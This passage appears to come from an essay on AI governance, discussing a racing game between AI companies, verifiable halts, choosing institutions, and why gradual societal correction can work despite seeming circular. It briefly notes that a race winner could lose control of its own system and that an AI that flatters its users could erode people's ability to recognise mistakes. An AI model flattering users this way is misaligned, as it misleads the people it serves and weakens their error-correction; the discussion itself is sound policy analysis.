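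Now suppose that racing alone is worth 12. Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. Good advice can help them see this, but they also need an enforceable agreement.

Judgement can still change the payoffs. If the companies realise that the winner of the race would probably lose control of its own system, racing alone may be worth much less than 12. The commenter is right that coordination is necessary, but separates it too sharply from judgement. Companies and governments are more likely to agree to a halt if they understand the danger, though they would still need a way to check that nobody is cheating.

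Better institutions could supply such checks, but people have to choose the institutions. Under one proposal, an AI would draft several designs and the most trusted existing institution would pick one. The new institution would then pick its own successor, and so on until the choice stopped changing. The process might produce a wise institution, or only one that is good at getting chosen.

### Whether a long correction is circular

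A long correction seems to require the competence it is supposed to produce, because people who are bad at strategy would have to plan it and people who are bad at philosophy would have to recognise when their philosophy had improved.

But people can improve without choosing well at first, provided they can recognise some of their mistakes afterwards. Suppose a society makes 100 equally important changes to its laws and habits, of which 50 help and 50 do harm. It later reverses 40% of the harmful changes and, by mistake, 20% of the helpful ones. That leaves 40 helpful changes and 30 harmful, so the society has improved. If the improvement also makes people slightly better at spotting mistakes, the next 100 changes will go better.

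This supports limiting how hard anyone pursues a single set of values. A commenter recommends taking a small step, seeing what happens, and then discussing what to do next. The commenter also warns that handing much of society's thinking to a few AI models would weaken the network of people who catch one another's errors.

Making changes in small steps fails when a change damages people's ability to recognise mistakes. If people come to like harmful changes as much as helpful ones, they may reverse 10 out of 50 of each, leaving 40 of each and no improvement. An AI that flatters its users could have this effect. A society can guard against this by trying a change in one place first and asking people elsewhere to judge the results.

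They also fail when a mistake is permanent. If 1 change in 1,000 causes an irreversible disaster, the chance of getting through 1,000 changes without one is about 37%. People therefore need to identify irreversible steps before taking them, which requires some strategic competence from the start. They don't need a complete theory of ethics to see that building a superintelligence might be one of those steps.

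The circularity objection is therefore too strong as a general argument, but it applies to the decision to begin a halt, because governments would have to agree on one using the judgement and institutions they have now. They could start with a short halt that they can verify and renew, instead of committing to thousands of years. At each renewal, they would face Dai's other worry, that people will end the halt too early because they think they are ready.
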